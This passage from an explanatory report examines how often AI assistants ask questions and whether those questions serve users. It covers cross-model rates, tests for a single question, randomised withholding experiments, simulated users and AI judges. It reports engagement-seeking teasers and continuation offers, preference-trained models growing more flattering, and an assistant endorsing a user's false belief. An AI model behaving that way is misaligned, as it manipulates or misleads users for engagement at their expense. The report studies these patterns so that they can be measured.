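| Vicuna 33B | 34.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 26.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 22.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 19.8% |

Borah and colleagues warn that these figures aren't causal rankings of the models, because the models had different users, topics, settings and dates. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo combine two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, while those for the other models come only from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Curiosity-oriented questions were almost twice as common in WildChat overall, so part of the two GPT models' lead may be due to their WildChat users.

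Topics also have a large effect. In WildChat, about 61% of the questions that followed academic messages were curiosity-oriented, as were almost 70% of those that followed messages containing an argument. Suppose two identical models each have a curiosity-oriented rate of 60% on academic topics and 20% on coding. If the first model asks 70% of its questions in academic conversations and the rest in coding, its overall rate is 48%. If the second asks only 30% in academic conversations, its rate is 32%. This 16-point gap is wider than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it comes entirely from the mix of topics.

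These are also shares of the questions asked, so a high rate doesn't mean that a model asks a lot.

### Measurements and impressions

Other comparisons have ranked companies' models in different orders. The Claude models asked questions most often in Su and Cardie's test, but GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude in Gulati and colleagues' office tasks. The two studies used different models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea that one company's models always ask more. The type of task probably matters at least as much as the company.

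The evidence for commonly mentioned differences varies in quality.

| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in office tasks | Measured in 100 sessions per model |
| Claude models asked more often than others about ambiguous facts | Measured, but in only about 5% of replies, with a request for direct answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 rarely asked about vague tasks | Measured, apparently on 17 tasks |
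| GPT-4 asked a larger share of exploratory questions than small open models | Counted in public logs with different users and topics |
| GPT-5.3 Instant ended replies with teasers | Examples from users and reporters, and OpenAI's promise to reduce them |
| GPT-5.5 Instant asks fewer unnecessary questions | OpenAI's statement, without figures |

The last two rows concern the experience of far more people than the first four, but their evidence is the weakest. Reporters pick striking examples, and a company announcing a new model has a reason to describe it favourably. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, ask questions.

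### Why the same model can behave differently

The Claude system prompts that Anthropic publishes apply to its apps, not to the developer API, which most benchmarks use. A researcher who finds that Claude asks three questions at once may therefore have tested it without the system prompt's instruction to ask only one.

OpenAI notes in the October 2025 Model Spec that a model used through the developer interface can't detect whether a person is at the other end. Some developers feed its output straight into another program, which expects a fixed format and can't answer questions. A model that has learned to avoid questions in that setting could ask fewer of them in a benchmark than in an app.

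Special modes change behaviour even more. ChatGPT's deep research mode, introduced in 2025, spends many minutes searching the web and then writes a report. At launch, it usually asked clarifying questions before starting, but the version for developers skipped that step. ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, also from 2025, ask students questions to make them work towards an answer. Comparing Guided Learning with an ordinary Claude chat would therefore mostly show the effects of tutoring software rather than differences between Gemini and Claude.

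Replies also depend on users' settings and histories. ChatGPT lets people choose its base style, tone and warmth, so two people who send the same message can get differently worded replies. It may also use stored information about them, such as their plans, which leaves it less to ask about. In the announcement's San Francisco example, GPT-5.3 Instant mentioned the user's upcoming move to New York, which wasn't in their message. The model presumably got this from stored information, though it may have made it up.

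The name of the model a user selects may not identify the model that replies. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the October 2026 update that shortened GPT-6's replies reached paying Plus and Pro subscribers only in the fallback model, which takes over when they use up their GPT-6 messages. A subscriber's replies could therefore become shorter partway through the day. In October 2025, OpenAI was also sending sensitive parts of some conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected.

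Frequent updates make it hard to compare results from different months. Between 22 January and 16 March 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, updated the model, replaced it with GPT-5.3 Instant and then updated that. In January, OpenAI also unintentionally reduced the Extended thinking time of GPT-5.2, and restored it in February. Such a change could easily affect test results, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning can affect how often a model asks for clarification.

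OpenAI published its new Model Spec on the same day as the October update to GPT-6. If ChatGPT has asked fewer questions since then, the update is a more direct explanation than the new rules. Because the update was released unevenly, researchers could check this by comparing donated chat histories from before and after 29 October. If closing offers became rarer for free users but not for subscribers using the main GPT-6 model, the update would be the most likely cause.

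## Assessing whether a question serves the user

A developer can often judge whether a single question helps the user by reading it alongside the conversation so far. Judging a model's general habit of asking is harder, because counting its questions doesn't show whether they help, and the developer has to know what would have happened without them.

### Six tests for a single question

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
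|---|---|---|
| Would different answers change the reply? | Questions the assistant asks out of habit | The value of exploratory questions, which may help the user without changing the reply |
| Can the user answer it? | Requests for technical details the user has never seen | Answers that are easy to give but wrong |
| Could the assistant have found out or assumed the answer? | Questions about something in an earlier message or attached file | The risk that the user won't notice a wrong assumption |
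| Does the wording leave every answer open, including that the frame is wrong? | Leading questions and hidden presuppositions | A slant spread over several questions |
| Is the burden or disclosure proportionate? | Ten questions before a simple answer, or a request for an exact bank balance | Small burdens that add up over months |
| Can the user stop without losing anything already promised? | Teasers, and answers held back for the next turn | Harmless offers that come too often |

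To check whether the answer to a question matters, a developer can write the two or three most likely answers, have the model reply to each, and compare the replies. A model's wording varies even when the user's answer is the same, so the developer should also generate several replies to one answer and check whether replies to different answers differ more than these do. Merely mentioning the user's answer doesn't count as a difference. If a would-be baker gives their age and the advice begins "At 42, you should…" but is otherwise the same, the assistant didn't need to ask.

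To check whether a question's wording is slanted, the developer can write the reply of someone who rejects its premise. For example, someone who doesn't plan to quit would have to correct the question "When will you hand in your notice?" instead of answering it. This check won't catch a slant that builds up over several questions. "What frustrates you at work?", "What do you love about baking?" and "Who would support you?" are each reasonable, but together they elicit only reasons to leave the job.

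How much a question burdens the user depends on the whole message. In the AI-led interviews that Zhang and colleagues studied, the bot had instructions to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of its turns that contained a question contained more than one. Students often answered only the first.

People may tell a chatbot more than its task requires. Five of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. But a user's willingness to answer doesn't justify asking for more than the task needs. An assistant advising on the bakery, for example, may need to know whether the user's savings would cover six months of costs, but not the exact balance.

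#### The bakery questions

The table applies the tests to four possible replies to "I'm thinking of quitting my job to open a bakery."

| Question | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want help deciding, or help planning the bakery?" | The two answers lead to very different replies, and the user can answer in a word | "Thinking of" already suggests that the user is still deciding |
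| "What would have to happen in the first year for you to be glad you left?" | Only the user can answer it, and they lose nothing by ignoring it | The advice may not change, and the wording imagines that the user has left |
| "Would you like me to turn this into a monthly budget?" | The user knows what they would get and can settle the matter in a word | It holds back promised work if the user had already asked for a budget |
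| "Isn't it time you did something you love?" | It is quick to answer, reveals little and is easy to ignore | The wording favours yes, and neither answer should change the advice |

The leading question passes several tests, but its slanted wording is reason enough to reject it, so a developer shouldn't simply count the passes.

The clarifying question is reasonable but not essential. The assistant could start helping the user decide, and mention that it can also help with planning.

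The exploratory question would be better as "What would make you glad you left, and what would make you glad you stayed?" This version takes longer to answer but gives staying and leaving equal weight. A reader can't tell from the question alone whether it would help the user think.

### Do people want exploratory questions?

Borah and colleagues tested this with 50 people in the United States, who made 230 judgements. They collected messages that a chatbot had answered without asking anything, and had a newer model write two questions for each message. Participants compared three replies: the chatbot's original answer, an ordinary question that clarified the task or kept the conversation going, and a curiosity-oriented question.

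Participants usually preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them more curious or more likely to continue the conversation. Reflective and exploratory-broadening questions did best, and questions about causes did worst. People were most open to questions when the message asked for advice or help with creative work or research, and less open when it asked for an explanation.

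The comparison always presented the direct answer as option A, the ordinary question as B and the curiosity-oriented question as C, so their order may have affected the choices. Another weakness is that the direct answers came from older collections of conversations, and current models would probably write better ones.

The ordinary questions could also be very weak. In the paper's sample item, someone is considering a career change but worries about regretting it. The ordinary question is "Would you like me to give a straightforward answer?", which isn't much use because the person has already asked for help. The curiosity-oriented question asks what would be hardest to give up and what they hope a new career would make possible. Participants also had to choose between an answer and a question, although an assistant can answer first and then ask.

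#### A criterion for usefulness

Borah and colleagues then defined a useful question by combining three judgements:

*useful = awakens curiosity, and a follow-up is warranted, and there is no burden*

A follow-up question counts as warranted if the participant thinks the assistant should or could ask one. Burden includes the participant finding the question annoying, invasive or unsafe. The criterion does not include which reply people preferred, because people sometimes prefer an approach that helps them less.

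A question counted as useful if at least two people, and at least two-thirds of those who judged it, found it useful. It counted as not useful if the same thresholds were met for "not useful". Of the 93 questions, 18 were useful (fewer than a fifth), 39 were not useful and 36 were ambiguous.

Many of the ambiguous items may reflect how few people judged each one. Items had about 2.5 judgements each, and an item with only two judges is always ambiguous if they disagree. Agreement was also lower than it looks. When picking a reply, 73.5–77.4% of an item's judges chose its most popular option on average, but two or three people picking among three options at random would produce about 63–67%. On whether the assistant should ask the curiosity-oriented question ("yes", "optional" or "no"), the figure was 61.9%, about what random answers would produce.

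A more serious problem is that the criterion doesn't separate thinking about a topic from staying in the chat. The survey asked which reply would make people "more curious or more likely to continue". A teaser about a mistake that ruins most new bakeries could pass all three parts of the criterion, because it arouses curiosity and takes no effort to answer. The criterion also doesn't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

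#### Predicting which questions will be useful

Borah and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 57 items that weren't ambiguous.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "not useful" | 68.5% | 0.406 | 0.500 |
| The kind of request | 65.2% | 0.625 | 0.663 |
| The type of question | 56.2% | 0.559 | 0.605 |
| The words in the message and question | 66.8% | 0.618 | 0.670 |

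Macro-F1 gives the useful and not useful classes equal weight. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random useful item above a random one that isn't useful, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers found some signal, but none was more accurate than always predicting "not useful". With only 18 useful items, the differences between the classifiers mean little.

Making a model ask is much easier. In a small trial with 80 of these messages, GPT-5 mini asked a question in 7.5% of its replies when told to answer directly and in 96.2% when told to ask if needed. Telling it to use judgement therefore did almost nothing to make it selective.

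### What users write next

The survey measured what people said they would do. Borah and colleagues also compared real users' replies to curiosity-oriented questions with the replies to ordinary ones. They matched each curiosity-oriented question with an ordinary one from the same model family and broad topic, choosing the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message.

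In WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, users' replies to curiosity-oriented questions were 3 to 11 words longer after statistical adjustment. An AI judge labelled these replies as curious about 10–14 percentage points more often. But users didn't consistently ask more questions, and the replies differed little in OASST1, where people wrote the assistant's turns.

Replies may be longer partly because users are answering the question. "Why do you think your first loaf failed?" calls for an explanation, so a longer reply containing "because" may show only that the user was cooperative. Comparing replies also leaves out users who saw the question and left.

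The matching was loose as well. In WildChat, replies with curiosity-oriented questions were longer than their matches by 0.8 standard deviations, whereas researchers usually aim for a difference below 0.1. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the users' previous messages were longer by half a standard deviation. Borah and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for how interested the user already was. In all four collections, the largest estimated effects were among users whose previous message contained the most reasoning. Borah and colleagues therefore present the results as associations.

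In a separate analysis over five turns, users who had received a curiosity-oriented question showed less curiosity than the comparison group on the first three turns, about the same on the fourth, and 1.4 points more on the fifth. The paper suggests that curiosity may emerge gradually, but every confidence interval included zero, so chance is the simpler explanation.

### Withholding questions at random

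A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. The model writes its replies as usual, and a program removes one kind of question for a randomly chosen half of users. The program can remove a continuation offer by deleting the last sentence, but removing a clarifying question could leave an empty reply, so the model has to answer on its best assumption instead.

Randomising users is better than randomising individual replies, because someone who has seen offers all week may start requesting the extra work unprompted. The analysis should include everyone in each group, since counting only people who answered the questions would miss those who left because of them.

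Suppose a developer runs two such experiments, the second only on requests where the model wanted to ask for clarification. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Messages per conversation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| With continuation offers | 6.0 | 80% |
| Without continuation offers | 4.5 | 80% |
| With clarifying questions | 5.0 | 84% |
| Without clarifying questions | 5.5 | 72% |

The offers add 1.5 messages to each conversation without helping users solve more tasks. The clarifying questions are worth keeping because, without them, users solve 12 fewer tasks in every 100 and conversations get longer as users correct the assistant's wrong guesses. A company that judged both experiments by conversation length, treating longer as better, would keep the offers and drop the clarifying questions, which is the worst combination for users.

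The equal success rates are convincing only if the experiment is large. With 200 users in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the drop from 84% to 72%, but the experiment could easily miss a five-point loss from removing the offers. With 10,000 users in each group, the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

An average can also hide harm to some users. Suppose a fifth of users are new to AI. Without offers, their success rate falls from 70% to 64% because they don't know what else to request. Everyone else's rises from 82.5% to 84%, so the overall rate stays at 80%. The developer might then keep the offers for new users.

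The developer also has to decide what counts as a task. If the would-be baker asks for a list of costs, accepts the offer of a cash forecast and uses it to get a loan, a count of solved tasks will miss the benefit unless it includes the forecast. Counting every accepted offer as a solved task would be just as misleading. Asking the baker a week later whether they used the forecast would be more informative.

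### Ratings, satisfaction and regret

When people rate a conversation at its end, they may favor traits that don't serve them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the two models trained on people's earlier preferences, but this training also made the models more verbose, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. The researchers warn that people reward such traits in the short term even though the traits may do harm later. A friendly but useless question could presumably raise ratings in the same way.

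Satisfaction has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues found that people who were asked clarifying questions were more satisfied but spent less time reviewing recommendations and accepted more faulty ones. A withholding experiment should therefore measure checking directly, for example by recording whether people open the sources. Researchers could also have volunteers try to use recommendations with planted mistakes, as long as they explain the mistakes before anyone acts on the recommendations.

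For larger decisions, developers should measure later regret. They could ask users after three months whether they would make the same choice again, and record reversals such as a cancelled lease. Suppose a leading question raises average satisfaction at the end of the chat from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5, but also raises from 9% to 15% the share of users who later wish they had kept their job. Developers who surveyed users only at the end of the chat would keep the question because they wouldn't see the increase in regret.

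Regret isn't a perfect measure either. A sensible decision can turn out badly through luck, although random assignment should spread that luck evenly between the groups. People also tend to justify what they have done, and those worst affected may not answer the survey. Reversals help because they don't depend on people's opinions of their own decisions.

### Can simulated users replace people?

A withholding experiment with real people can take months, so developers may want to run it on simulated users first. The evidence from 2026 suggests that simulated users can help compare versions of an assistant but are poor at showing which questions burden or mislead people.

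Simulated users tend to make an assistant look too capable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that the same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People gave information in fragments, with messages of three words or fewer making up 29% of their turns, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the user. In one example, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier and GPT-4o took three. An assistant needs clarifying questions more when users write in fragments, so experiments with simulated users may understate the value of those questions.

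#### Answering and leaving

Many tests supply the simulated user with the answers, as CLARITI's training did, so they can't show whether a real person would know them. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, a software test from 2026, the simulated user has a detailed document of requirements. *ClarEval*'s (2026) follows a script that pairs each expected topic with an answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o is given the expected question and its answer. It returns the answer if the model's question matches and "irrelevant" otherwise, even if the question is a good one that the test's designers hadn't thought of.

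*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compared simulated customers with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations to measure how reluctant the simulated ones were to leave. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers were still weighing the decision 75% of the time, compared with 45% for the real ones.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether models could read 735 real conversations and predict when the user would give up. Each conversation had eight turns, so picking a turn at random would be right 12.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 3.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10.7%. Altering a smaller model's internal activity to make it behave more like a user made it give up more often, but it picked the right turn hardly any more often.

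A user's patience may depend on what they have already said. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that the benefits of training an assistant with simulated users carried over to people. But people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulation's simple model of impatience couldn't explain. The paper suggests they stopped once they felt they had said enough.

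#### Accepting a false premise

Simulated users may resist bad framing much better than people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

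The simulator seemed to respond mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that an AI judge considered false, 12.2% of real users objected, compared with 58.1% of simulated ones. In one case, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained what was wrong with it.

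A leading question based on a false premise could look harmless in simulation because the simulated user corrects the premise. Other simulators, including two based on Claude models, were closer to real users in how differently they reacted to challenges and endorsements, so developers need to check each simulator separately.

#### The same persona can become a different person

Simulating users also undermines the main advantage of a randomised experiment, that the two groups are alike. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. One coach uses technical language about exercise, so the model may start writing as a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, so the model may write as someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, that may be because he is easier to please,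 not because his coach is better.

The same could happen when a developer withholds a question. If an assistant asks about profit margins, the simulated baker may become an experienced businessperson.

Lin and colleagues propose checking for this with traits that the conversation can't have changed. Suppose 60% of simulated users say they have children after being asked about profit margins, and 40% say so otherwise. The difference between the two groups is half the sum of the gaps:

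*0.5 × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2*

Asking about margins can't change whether someone has children, so if the share of parents differs between the groups, they contain different people. Small differences will also arise by chance. Adding relevant details to the persona, such as business experience, can reduce the mismatch, but adding less relevant ones sometimes makes it worse.

#### What simulation is good for

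Simulated users can be useful for rough comparisons. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to create a simulated twin of each participant, and the twins reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the models. But they predicted individual preferences poorly, and the position of a reply affected them more than it affected people. Such twins might identify the better of two assistants without showing which users want more questions.

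Some groups may get worse service than simulations indicate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Tests with people are still needed even when several simulators are used. *Wrong Together* (2026) distinguishes agreement between simulators from accuracy, since they may all make the same mistake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

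### Can AI judges do the scoring?

AI judges often overrate how a conversation felt. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. It also rated people as much more likely to want to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

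An automatic check of the result isn't enough either. The customer-service test checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and considered it unfinished or unsuccessful in 33% of those that passed. The paper concludes that the check is too narrow. That probably explains part of the mismatch, but customers can't see the database, so some may have been happy even when the agent changed the wrong booking. Developers need both the check and people's judgments, and should look closely at cases where the two differ.

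A judge's consistency can also be misleading. When Huang's judge labelled the same messages twice, its labels matched almost perfectly, but it caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a public collection.

AI judges are probably more reliable on narrow checks of the text, such as whether the user has already supplied the answer or whether a message contains three questions at once. They are riskier for identifying leading questions, where the judge Borah and colleagues used often disagreed with people.

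### When the user enjoys a long conversation

Suppose someone talks to an assistant about bread for an hour most evenings. They have no task to complete, enjoy its questions and would give it the highest rating. The conversation is what this user wants, so its length isn't a sign of failure.

Withholding the assistant's offers and new topics would show how much they lengthen the conversation. If the user still talks for 55 minutes, the length is mostly their own choice. If they stop after 15, the result is harder to interpret, because the offers may have been keeping them from leaving or may have made the assistant good company, as a friend's questions do.

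Asking users the next day how long they had wanted to talk would help show whether the questions served them. If a user keeps talking for an hour, and an hour is what they wanted, they are probably getting what they want, but if they wanted only 20 minutes, they have a reason to want fewer questions even if they enjoyed answering each one.

Asking users whether they approve of the time they spend with an assistant could fail for a person who has come to depend on it and approves of every minute. Lost sleep or less time with friends would be better evidence, but a company would have to ask intrusive questions to learn about either. A study could collect this information with users' consent. In the meantime, the company could let users choose how often the assistant introduces new topics, and make sure it doesn't respond to a goodbye with another question.
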